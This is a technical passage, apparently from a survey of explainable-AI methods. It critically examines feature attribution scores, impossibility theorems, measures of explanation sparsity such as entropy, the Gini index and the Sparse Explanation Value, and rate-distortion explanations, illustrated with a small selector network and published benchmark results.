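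Every row is correct by its own definition. In the all-one row, the scores must add up to 0 because the output is also 1 at that reference, and d2 gets no credit because it is 1 in both inputs. Only the gradient gives non-zero scores to exactly the features in the sufficient set {a1, a2, d2}, though random replacements also give those three features the largest scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They want anyone who publishes attribution scores to also report the reference, value function and other choices.

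### Can a better reference settle it?

One proposal is to choose a reference that means something in the application. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends that medical users choose a counterfactual as the reference, meaning an input that resembles the patient's data but that the model classifies differently. It treats the scores from a perfect counterfactual as ideal, and proves that the closer the reference is to that counterfactual, the smaller the upper bound on the error of integrated gradients. The proof assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but in a ReLU network it jumps when a unit switches on or off. More seriously, an input may have several perfect counterfactuals. Flipping any one of a1, a2 or d2 changes the selector's output, and whichever feature is flipped to make the reference gets all the credit.

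Looking at more inputs doesn't necessarily help either. Practitioners often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model on ring-shaped data where one feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, even though the output depends on that feature. SHAP mixes values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the model's behaviour there cancels the feature's effect. The paper proposes shuffling each column of the data independently and computing the scores on the shuffled inputs. It proves that a feature's score is zero on every combination of values that shuffling can produce exactly when the model ignores the feature on those combinations. A zero at a single input, such as the selector's zero for a2, doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

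### Features that only work together

The scores of ½ for a1 and d2 suggest that each feature did half the work. But starting from the all-zero reference, neither one alone changes the output at all. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure this kind of mismatch with an insertion error. For a set S of features restored to an all-zero input, it compares the actual change in output with the sum of the scores α_i:

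$$\mathrm{InsErr}(S) = \Big|\,f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S}\alpha_i\,\Big|$$

For the selector, the error is ½ when S is {a1} or {d2}, and 0 when S contains both or neither. The total error is 1, and no other pair of scores gives a lower total. A single score of 1 for the group {a1, d2}, counted only when both are present, gives no error.

You et al. prove a lower bound on the total error for functions that add two products of features, with a third of the features in both products. They calculate that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features. If scores are instead assigned to groups of features, a sum of m products needs at most m groups to reach zero error.

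The total error grows exponentially with n, but so does the number of possible sets S. If all n features are 1 and every score is zero, the total insertion error is 2·2^(n/3) across 2ⁿ sets, so the average error per set shrinks towards zero as n grows. The errors are concentrated in the few sets that complete a product, but those may be the sets a user cares about.

The theorems are about networks built to compute their output as a sum of contributions from features or groups. But the insertion error depends only on the target function and the scores, so the same arithmetic applies to scores calculated afterwards, such as SHAP or integrated gradients. Groups also make explanations longer. The system built by You et al. uses up to 20 groups per input, each containing a fifth of the features.

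### The same score for opposite behaviour

People often want scores so they can predict what the model would do if the input changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any method that is both complete and linear can do no better at this than random guessing. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

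Two tiny models with a single feature z illustrate the idea of the proof:

$$A(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad B(z) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12)$$

Let the reference be z = 0 and the input z = 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 for both. But if z rises slightly above 1, A's output rises and B's falls. Suppose someone has to guess this direction from the score alone. Because the score is the same for both models, they answer "up" with the same probability q for each. They are right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person had not seen the score.

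The full theorem covers models with many features. It assumes a class of models rich enough that one can change a model's behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere without changing the scores, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the user knows only the model's class and the scores, and that success means success in the worst case over that class. Scores could therefore still be good predictors for most of the networks people train, but their definitions don't guarantee this, so it would have to be shown empirically for those networks.

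The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it does differ between A and B. But it is the same for a model that keeps rising as for one that turns downwards at z = 1.01.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task concretely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a2 matters at the selector's example input, a user can flip a2 and run the network again. This single run gives the right answer, whereas integrated gradients from the all-zero reference gave the wrong one. Deletion curves, a common test of attribution scores, also rely on running the model on altered inputs. The advice seems good when the question concerns one or two specific changes, but it is harder to follow when nobody knows which combination of a thousand features to try.

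### Replies to the theorem

There seems to be no published refutation, and the two-model example suggests why one is unlikely. Later work changes the assumptions instead.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation adds information for someone who already knows the model's output at x. The definition compares all models in a class that give this output with the smaller set that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a large enough random sample of inputs, there is some chance that the smaller set cannot produce every pattern of outputs that the larger set can. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out some behaviour in a tiny region around x is enough to meet it.

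Even so, gradients fail the test for differentiable functions in general, because a model's slope at x doesn't restrict what it does a short distance away. They pass if the gradient can change only at a limited rate. SHAP passes for decision trees of limited depth but fails when depth is unlimited. The SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share a coordinate with x, and a deep enough tree can fit any finite sample without changing these. So a user who knows that a model is simple or stable can learn something from its scores, and Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such information along with the explanation. Their theorems concern tabular data, so the implications for networks that process images or text are less clear.

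They also study anchors, which are rules describing a region around x, and measure the share of inputs in that region that get the same label. An anchor with a share of exactly 100% is informative however deep the tree, but one with a lower share is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. A sufficient set is like an anchor with a share of 100%, so a user can learn something about the selector from {a1, a2, d2} without assuming anything about how the rest of the network works.

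In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) object to the usual axioms. They consider methods that are complete, linear and sensitive, where sensitive means that a feature with no effect on the model gets a score of zero. If such a method also meets a continuity condition, its scores stay close to the gradient multiplied by x − x′, within a bound that grows with the model's curvature. For a linear model, the scores equal this product. They extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the closer the smoothed network is to the original, the higher its curvature and the looser the bound, which becomes very loose. On the selector, the gradient times x − x′ gives 1, 0 and 1, twice the scores from integrated gradients.

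Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds scores up from very simple models. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary evenly. This version gives up completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still has the same problem. With only one feature, the score is the model's output, which is 1 for both A and B.

### Rankings that change after retraining

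Correlated features cause a separate difficulty when people compare several trained models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two models score a pair of correlated features in opposite orders. Faithful means that the ranking follows each model's own scores, and stable means that it is the same for all models. Complete here means only that the ranking decides every pair, which has nothing to do with whether scores add up. The proof takes a few lines. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, a stable one must do so for both models, and it then contradicts one model's scores. (Their summary of the earlier theorem, that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, is wrong, since integrated gradients have both.)

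The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether models do disagree in this way. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times with different random seeds, each feature can rank first about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees trained in sequence, they derive the disagreement from an idealised account of training. For neural networks, they must also assume that training makes one feature dominant in each correlated group and that the random starting weights determine which one.

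The scores in their theorem measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset, though the same proof would work at a single input if two models disagreed there. The theorem does not show that a ranking is wrong about the model it came from. A lender who retrains a model and then gives applicants a different main reason for refusing them may be describing both models correctly. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce, but one model refused the applicant, and it may have relied on only one of the tied features.

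## How is the sparsity of an explanation measured?

The attribution methods in the last section gave the selector's example input between two and six non-zero scores, although the network and the input were the same each time. A measure of sparsity can describe such a list of scores, or it can describe the decision itself by the number of features needed to change or reproduce it. A short list of scores doesn't imply that the decision depends on few features.

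### Measuring a list of scores

Consider two explanations of the same output, with one score for each of six features:

$$A = (0.80,\ 0.09,\ 0.06,\ 0.05,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad B = (0.50,\ 0.50,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero scores, which *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Martínez, 2020) uses as a measure of complexity. It is 4 for A and 2 for B. A common variant counts only the scores above a threshold. Another option is to show the user only the k largest scores. If k is fixed in advance, the length of the explanation does not depend on the model, so it makes more sense to pick the smallest k for which the k largest scores add up to at least some chosen share of the total.

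Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy instead. They divide the size of each score by the total to get a share p_i, ignoring signs, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy H is 0 if one feature has all the credit and ln n if all n features have equal credit. Raising e to the power H gives the number of features with equal credit that would have the same entropy, which is 2.04 for A and exactly 2 for B.

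The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally people share wealth. With the sizes of the scores sorted from smallest, c₍₁₎, to largest, c₍ₙ₎, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{n-k+\tfrac12}{n}$$

It is 0 if all scores are equal and approaches 1 if one feature out of many has everything.

| Measure | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero scores | 4 | 2 | B |
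| Scores above 0.1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Largest scores that cover 75% of the total | 1 | 2 | A |
| Largest scores that cover 90% of the total | 3 | 2 | B |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 0.714 | 0.693 | B |
| Gini index (higher is sparser) | 0.713 | 0.667 | A |

So the measures split evenly between A and B. A is the better explanation for someone who will only read one item, and B for someone who wants the full list. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, calls entropy convenient to compute but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity. The formula for the Gini index gives no reason to expect a closer match.

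The main argument for the Gini index comes from signal processing. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria, most of them taken from the study of wealth. One criterion, called Robin Hood, requires sparsity to fall when part of a large value is moved to a smaller one. For example, moving 1 from the largest value in (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second smallest gives (0, 2, 3, 4). The count of non-zero values fails this criterion because it stays at three, while the Gini index falls from 0.47 to 0.36. The Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures that meets all six criteria.

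But two of the other criteria seem wrong for explanations. One is that duplicating every value should leave sparsity unchanged, but an explanation with twice as many items takes longer to read. The other is that adding zeros should increase sparsity. If k features have equal scores and the other n − k have zero, the Gini index is 1 − k/n. B therefore scores 0.67 with six features and would score 0.98 with a hundred, even though it would still consist of the same two features. The index works for comparing two explanations over the same features, but not for comparing a short input with a long one.

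Images of handwritten digits pose a related problem, because they are mostly black and their explanations have a high Gini index whatever the model. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore focuses on how much a change in training raises the index. It compares two ways of training an image classifier. One penalises large weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, and the other trains on inputs altered slightly to cause the most error. On small colour photographs, training on altered inputs raised the index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 points, while the weight penalty raised the index by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. For one-layer models on tables of data, the two did about equally well. Pushing weights towards zero is therefore not a reliable way to get sparse explanations of deep networks.

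Combining explanations can also make them less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations with scores (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an entropy of 0. Their average, (−½, ½), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Averaging over many models or noisy inputs makes scores more stable but tends to lengthen the list of features in the explanation.

### The threshold and the unit

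Scores from a large network are rarely exactly zero, so in practice a count needs a threshold, and the count can depend on the threshold chosen. With random replacements, the selector's Shapley values have sizes of 0.29, 0.21, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04. The count is six with no threshold, five above 0.05, three above 0.1 and one above 0.25.

A fixed threshold also treats long inputs differently from short ones. If a text has 20 words and each holds a twentieth of the total credit, no score is above a threshold of 0.1. The count is then zero, the sparsest result possible, even though the credit is spread as evenly as it can be. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, counted scores above a threshold for five language models and also reported the Gini index. Some of their sentences came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six attribution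 methods they tried could give explanations of significantly different complexity for male and female inputs, so an average over all users can hide that one group gets longer explanations.

The count also depends on the unit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, 50,176 pixels, or 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An explanation that highlights one patch has 1 item if the unit is a patch and 256 if it is a pixel. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on models that read scanned documents, where the unit for text could be a word fragment, a whole word or a line. Methods that hide parts of the input work on groups, which gives them lower complexity scores than gradients, which give a score to every number. To make the comparison fair, Saifullah and colleagues first converted all scores to the level of words and patches.

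One way to score a group is to add up the scores within it, scaling down the totals of larger groups. This can lose information, because scores of opposite sign cancel. At the selector's example input, the gradient is +1 for a1 and −1 for a2. If the two address bits form one group, its score is 0 and the explanation contains only d2, even though flipping either address bit changes the output.

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for networks whose inputs are graphs, measures sparsity by entropy because entropy applies both to explanations that score features and to those that only select them. For a selection of k features, the entropy is ln k, so it ranks selections in the same order as a count of their features.

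### A sparse list can be useless

A list that gives all the credit to d0 has an entropy of 0 and the highest possible Gini index, even though d0 is idle at the example input. The measures so far can't detect this because they don't use the model.

Nguyen and Martínez propose *effective complexity*, the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be kept for the expected error from not knowing the rest to stay within a chosen tolerance. In this example, the tolerance is zero and the features that aren't kept vary over all their values. The selector's Shapley values with random replacements have six non-zero entries, but the top three, a1, a2 and d2, fix the output, so the effective complexity is 3. The linear fit to all 64 inputs has only four non-zero weights, one for each data bit. Keeping those four isn't enough because the address can still vary, so the effective complexity is 6.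 The linear fit is therefore sparser than the Shapley values by the count of non-zero entries, but less sparse by effective complexity.

Effective complexity still depends on a feature ranking from an attribution method. A more direct approach is to search over sets of features and run the model on each.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun and colleagues introduced the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), a measure of sparsity for models that make yes-or-no decisions. Let x be an input with decision 1, such as a loan applicant whom the model labels high-risk, and let r be a reference input with decision 0. They build r from the average of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature.

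Each feature can take its value from x or from r. With p features there are 2^p such mixtures, and they form the corners of a p-dimensional cube, or *hypercube*. One corner is x and the opposite corner is r. Moving along an edge exchanges one feature. As before, f(x_S; r) is the model's output when the features in S come from x and the others from r. Then

$$\mathrm{SEV}^- = \min_S\{\,p-|S| : f(x_S; r) = 0\,\}, \qquad \mathrm{SEV}^+ = \min_S\{\,|S| : f(x_S; r) = 1\,\}$$

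SEV− is the smallest number of features that must change from the input's values to their reference values to reverse the model's decision on the input. SEV+ is the smallest number of features that must change from their reference values to the input's values to produce the original decision.

If the selector's reference is the all-zero input, the example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), differs from it only in a1 and d2. Setting either of them to 0 changes the output to 0, so SEV− is 1. Starting from the reference, both must be set to 1 to make the output 1, so SEV+ is 2. The smallest guaranteed sufficient set has three members.

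| Question about the selector's output of 1 | Smallest set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Which features, moved to the reference, change it? | {a1} or {d2} | 1 |
| Which features, copied into the reference, produce it? | {a1, d2} | 2 |
| Which features guarantee it whatever the others do? | {a1, a2, d2} | 3 |

All three sizes are correct for this decision, so a claim that it "depends on one feature" is ambiguous unless it specifies which size is meant. SEV+ cannot exceed the size of the smallest guaranteed sufficient set, provided the other features are allowed to take their reference values, because a set that guarantees the decision for all allowed values of those features also guarantees it at the reference values. The extra member here is a2, which is 0 in both x and r. SEV can't include a feature that has the same value in both, however much the decision depends on it.

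SEV− can be larger than SEV+. Sun and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The model rates this applicant as high-risk. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000–10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Changing the reference's loan amount to the applicant's is enough to make the reference high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. But reducing the applicant's loan doesn't make the applicant low-risk unless the housing or the education changes too, so SEV− is 2. Two explanations have that size, and SEV provides no basis for choosing between them.

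A breadth-first search finds these numbers by trying each exchange alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on until one works. This guarantees that no smaller set would work. The search is quick only when the answer is small, because the number of sets to try grows rapidly. With 23 features, there are 23 single exchanges, but 10,902 sets of up to four and 145,498 of up to six.

### Why the two directions differ

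In a linear model, SEV+ and SEV− differ in the total that the features' contributions must reach. Suppose the model outputs 1 when its score is above zero, and the reference r has a score of −m. Changing each feature from its value in r to its value in x adds some contribution to the score. These contributions add up to C, so x has a score of C − m. SEV+ is the smallest number of contributions that add up to more than m, and SEV− is the smallest number that add up to at least C − m.

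For example, suppose the contributions are 3, 2, 2 and 1, so C is 8. If the reference is close to the decision boundary, with m = 1, then SEV+ is 1 and SEV− is 3. If it is far from the boundary, with m = 5, then SEV+ is 3 and SEV− is 1, even though the contributions are the same. A low SEV in one direction may therefore reflect only how far the reference is from the boundary.

Sun and colleagues trained two kinds of linear model, a small neural network, and boosted trees on several public datasets, without trying to make the explanations short. The table gives the range of average values across the four models.

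| Data and decision | Features | SEV− | SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit: risk of default | 20 | 1.29–1.74 | 1.00–1.10 |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 14 | 1.13–1.21 | 1.96–2.97 |
| COMPAS: rearrest within two years | 7 | 1.13–1.53 | 1.01–1.12 |
| FICO: serious late payment | 23 | 2.46–3.58 | 1.00–1.28 |
| MIMIC-III: death in hospital | 14 | 1.14–1.21 | 4.27–5.26 |

On German Credit, changing one or two features to typical values usually reverses the decision, even for models that use all 20 features. This is the main evidence that models without a fixed sparse structure can have sparse explanations. But the number of features needed can be very different if we start from a typical case and change its features instead. For the intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, changing about one measurement to a typical value is enough to remove the prediction of death, while a typical patient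 must be given four or five of the real patient's measurements before the model predicts death.

FICO is the opposite case and the hardest for SEV−. Sun and colleagues put the average for boosted trees at about 4, and their detailed results give 3.58. Even with the search limited to six exchanges, it took more than a second for over a third of the applicants and up to 69 seconds for one. (For a sixth dataset, on diabetes, the published figures for the neural network and the boosted trees repeat those for FICO digit for digit, so only the linear results are usable.)

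The clearest comparison between sparse models and sparse explanations is on the Adult dataset. A linear model in which 88% of the coefficients were zero had an average SEV+ of 1.95. Another linear model, trained for low SEV+, had no zero coefficients and an average of 1.00. So a model doesn't need a fixed sparse structure to have sparse explanations, as measured by SEV+. But the dense model's low average may be partly due to the position of the reference. If training leaves the reference just below the boundary, changing almost any one feature can move it across. Sun and colleagues checked that training didn't simply make the model predict the negative class more often, but they don't report how close the reference was to the boundary after training.

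### When some features are off limits

An explanation that requires an applicant to be older is of little use. *Restricted SEV* is the same as SEV−, except that certain features must keep the input's values. In the selector, fixing a1 makes no difference because changing d2 still reverses the output. If both are fixed, the case has no explanation because no other feature differs from the reference.

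On COMPAS, with age and sex barred from explanations, a linear model's decision was unexplainable for 34.4% of the people it predicted would reoffend. For each of them, the model still predicted reoffending when every feature except age and sex was set to its reference value, that of a typical low-risk person. Anyone auditing the model would want to know this, and a count of features can easily hide it.

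The average restricted SEV for this model was 3.20, but few people had an explanation of about three features. About a third had no explanation, and Sun and colleagues assign these cases a value equal to the number of features in the model, here seven. The average for everyone else was about 1.2, so most people had a very short explanation.

The model still uses age and sex when they are barred from the explanation, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a restricted explanation can therefore obscure bias.

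### Training for a low SEV

If explanations are too long, one can retrain the model to shorten them. SEV is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient and training can't reduce it directly. Sun and colleagues add a penalty that aims for a value of 1:

$$\ell^- = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\max\Big(\min_j\, g\big(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ taken from } r\big),\ \tfrac12\Big)$$

Here g is the model's probability for decision 1, and the sum covers the n⁺ training cases with that decision. For each case, the penalty uses the single exchange that lowers the probability most. If the resulting probability is above ½, the decision hasn't changed, and training pushes the probability down. Below ½, the penalty is constant. A similar term reduces SEV+, and another keeps the reference on the negative side. The model trains for 70 rounds on accuracy alone and then for 30 with the penalties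 added.

Sun and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as negligible. For some datasets this is fair, but it was larger on FICO and Diabetes:

| Data and model | SEV− before and after | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 1.21 → 1.03 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 1.53 → 1.24 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| FICO, neural network | 2.83 → 1.52 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| FICO, boosted trees | 3.58 → 1.84 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
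| Diabetes, linear (both kinds) | 1.49–1.53 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.56 |

On FICO, where explanations were longest, shortening them lowered accuracy by 4 or 5 points for the models in the table. On Diabetes, accuracy fell by 6 points, although explanations were already short. On COMPAS, the restricted version reduced the unexplainable share from 34.4% to 3.35% and accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65. In every case, the short explanations describe the retrained model, not the original.

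### Choosing the reference

How meaningful SEV is depends on its reference. If the selector's reference is a = (1,1), d = (1,1,1,0) instead of all zeros, the output at the reference is still 0, but now the only single exchange that reverses the decision is a2. SEV+ falls from 2 to 1, and the explanation changes from "a1 or d2" to "a2", even though the network and the input are the same.

In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) describe a further problem with typical values. A 21-year-old with a 3-year credit history might learn that a 15-year history would have led to approval. This explanation is short and true of the model, but it describes someone who started borrowing at six. Sun et al. want explanations to be *close*, meaning that the reference isn't too different from the person, and *credible*, meaning that the person with the changed values resembles real people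 with the opposite decision.

Their main proposal is to use several references. An algorithm clusters the people who received the opposite decision, and each applicant is compared with the centre of the nearest cluster. The number of references stays small, so an expert can check them all in advance. To make explanations more credible, the search can also keep exchanging features after the first reversal, until the mixture falls where real cases are common. This adds features to the explanation, and Sun, Wang and Rudin admit that it is hard to decide where to stop.

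Closeness can conflict with sparsity. On FICO, moving the reference nearer to the decision boundary raised the average SEV− from 2.76 to 4.95 for one linear model and from 2.46 to 4.57 for another, as expected from the arithmetic for linear models. But using cluster centres as references sometimes gave explanations that were both closer and shorter, for example on COMPAS and German Credit.

The *flexible references* method shifts each reference value slightly, within a limited range of the values seen in the data, to where the model's output is lowest. This moves the reference away from the boundary and often shortens explanations. For one FICO applicant, the explanation based on the single average reference required three changes, including an increase from 10 to 21.47 satisfactory accounts. With a flexible reference, it required only two.

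The tree-based version only works for decision trees. It treats every leaf with the opposite decision as a possible reference and counts the fewest features that must change to reach one. Sun, Wang and Rudin searched through many small trees of nearly equal accuracy and found some for which this count averages exactly 1.00. However, they also prove that the value is 1 whenever changing the answer to some question on the path would lead immediately to the opposite decision. This is common in small trees, so the average of 1.00 is less impressive than it sounds. In the selector's tree, the last question is always about a data bit, and its two answers lead to opposite outputs. The value is therefore 1 for every input, even though the explanation "d2 was 1" omits the address that made d2 relevant.

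### In what sense is SEV completely faithful?

Sun and colleagues call SEV explanations "completely faithful", and in one sense they clearly are. An SEV− explanation is a claim that the decision would change if certain features had certain other values. The search has run the model on exactly that input, so the claim is true without approximation. Attribution scores have no such check. When Sun and colleagues exchanged features in the order given by SHAP or LIME scores, they had to exchange about half of the seven COMPAS features on average to reverse a decision by boosted trees, compared with an average SEV− of 1.13.

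But the claim covers only that input. Knowing that a 15-year credit history would have led to approval doesn't show whether 5 years would have been enough, or whether 15 years would be enough for someone who also differed in another way. Two models that agree on the mixtures of x and r have the same SEV even if they disagree everywhere else, and SEV doesn't show how either model reaches its decision.

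The choice of reference can also make a model look more sensible than it is. Sun and colleagues compare SEV− with DiCE, a method that searches for nearby inputs with the opposite decision. For one person whom the COMPAS model predicted would reoffend, DiCE found that the prediction would change if the person had five juvenile crimes instead of one, while SEV− found that it would change with one prior crime instead of two. Sun and colleagues call DiCE's answer nonsensical, and it is bad advice, but it correctly describes a fault in the model that a developer would want to know about. SEV− is unlikely to find this fault because it replaces a person's values with those of a typical low-risk person, who has few crimes, so it rarely tests whether more crimes would lower the predicted risk. Both explanations are faithful, but SEV−'s is more useful to the person affected.

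Some mixtures may also be impossible, such as a person who has worked for more years than they have lived. Sun and colleagues suggest changing causally related features together, which requires knowing how they are related.

SEV was built for tables in which each feature means something by itself. People can understand "no credit history" as a reason, but not the brightness of one pixel, and an average pixel value doesn't represent a typical case the way an average income does. The search also doesn't scale to pixels, since a 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels to try. Dividing the image into 196 patches leaves 19,110 pairs, which is feasible, but someone then has to decide what a typical patch looks like.

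## How much faithfulness is lost when an explanation is made smaller?

The Sparse Explanation Value counts only exchanges that reverse the decision, so it cannot account for an explanation that is slightly inaccurate but much shorter. Comparing such explanations requires a measure of faithfulness that allows intermediate values. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) takes one from data compression, where engineers weigh the size of a compressed file against the error in the decompressed data.

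### Distortion and size

Suppose an explanation names the features in a set S. Keep those features at their values in the input x, replace all the others with random draws, and call the result y. The *distortion* D(S) is half the expected squared change in the output, and R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)^2\Big], \qquad R(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,|S| : D(S)\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

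If the output is always 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the output flips. For the selector's example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), with a fair coin flip for every bit outside S, the best sets are these:

| Features kept | Best set | Chance that the output stays at 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | {d2} | 5/8 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | {a1, d2} or {a2, d2} | 3/4 | 0.125 |
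| 3 | {a1, a2, d2} | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the random address picks d2 a quarter of the time, which gives 1. Otherwise it picks a random bit, so the chance is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

Shortening this explanation from three features to two lowers its faithfulness by 0.125, and each further cut lowers it by 0.0625, so the first cut accounts for half of the total loss. The best one-feature explanation is not much better than none, since knowing d2 raises the chance of predicting the output correctly only from 50% to 62.5%.

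A longer explanation can also be less faithful. Adding d0 to {d2} raises the distortion from 0.1875 to 0.25, because d0 is then fixed at 0, which makes the output 0 whenever the address picks d0. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this can happen when an explanation of a single output is measured by the probability that the output stays the same, and proves that adding a feature never lowers that probability when it is averaged over all inputs.

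### Why the smallest set is hard to find

For the selector, we can try every set, but a large model has far too many sets, and each one needs an average over a huge number of random completions. Macdonald and colleagues consider models with binary inputs and outputs and ask whether some set of at most k features keeps the output the same with probability at least δ. This problem is NP^PP-complete for any ½ ≤ δ < 1. NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, and PP contains problems of deciding whether something happens in more than half of all cases. NP^PP combines the two, and this problem needs both because we have to find a set and then work out a probability to check it.

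Finding a small set remains hard in general even if the set may be somewhat larger than necessary. Naming all d features gives a set at most d times as large as necessary. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly anything better than the full list.

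The proof builds a logical formula into the model and relies on the problem of deciding whether any choice of 0s and 1s for the formula's variables makes it true. The model outputs 1 if its inputs make the formula true or if a long list of extra input bits are all 1. Each variable has several copies among the inputs and counts as 1 only if all its copies are 1, so a variable whose copies are set at random is nearly always 0. The input to be explained is all 1s.

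If the puzzle has a solution, a short explanation can fix the copies of the variables that are 1 in that solution, because the other variables almost always come out 0 by chance. If there is no solution, only the extra bits can produce a 1, and the explanation has to include nearly all of them. With ten variables and a required probability of 90%, seven copies of each are enough, so a solvable puzzle has an explanation of at most 70 features. An unsolvable one needs at least 10,000 if there are enough extra bits. Even a crude approximation of the smallest explanation's size would distinguish 70 from 10,000 and so show whether the puzzle has a solution. If a fast method could do this for every formula, P would equal NP.

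ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions, so the theorem applies to them. It rules out a fast method with a guarantee for every network. But this is a worst-case result, and image classifiers aren't trained to be hard to explain. The theorem doesn't show that explanations of trained networks are long, or even that they are usually hard to find. Macdonald and colleagues conclude that heuristics are justified, which seems right, but a user can't tell from a heuristic's output whether a smaller explanation exists. If it returns 300 pixels, the model may depend on all 300, or the search may have missed a set of 30.

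Finding the smallest explanation can still be hard when no loss is allowed, even though this requirement removes probabilities from the problem. According to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), the smallest set of features that guarantees the output is easy to find for a single weighted sum with a threshold, because one can rank the features by importance and take them from the top. The problem is already NP-complete for decision trees, which are usually considered easy to interpret. For networks with hidden layers, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP, because checking a candidate set means ruling out every combination of values for the other features that would change the output. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) proves that even approximating the smallest set is hard for ReLU networks, whether the other features vary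 within a range, are random, or take the values of one reference input, as in SEV+.

### A price for each feature

To get a usable method, Macdonald and colleagues allow features to be partly kept. A soft mask s gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the altered input becomes a blend of the original value and the random draw n:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1-s_i)\,n_i, \qquad \text{minimise}\quad D(s) + \lambda\sum_i s_i$$

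The mask can now change gradually, so it can be optimised by gradient descent. The number λ sets the penalty for keeping a feature, and a larger λ gives a sparser mask. The method estimates the mean and variance of the values in each layer from those in the layer before, assuming the values follow a bell curve, instead of averaging over many random inputs. The distortion it minimises is therefore an approximation.

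A fixed penalty λ per feature can't reach every point on the curve. If the selector's features must be either kept or dropped, the objective is 3λ with three features, 0.125 + 2λ with two, 0.1875 + λ with one, and 0.25 with none. Keeping three gives the lowest value when λ is below 1/12, and keeping none gives the lowest when λ is above it. Keeping one or two is never best at any λ, so someone who wants the best two-feature explanation has to fix the number of features directly.

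Macdonald and colleagues compared their method with seven others, including SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs. For each method, they started from a random image, restored the original pixels in order of their scores, and tracked the distortion. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs, it fell fastest with their method at first, but other methods did better after more pixels were restored.

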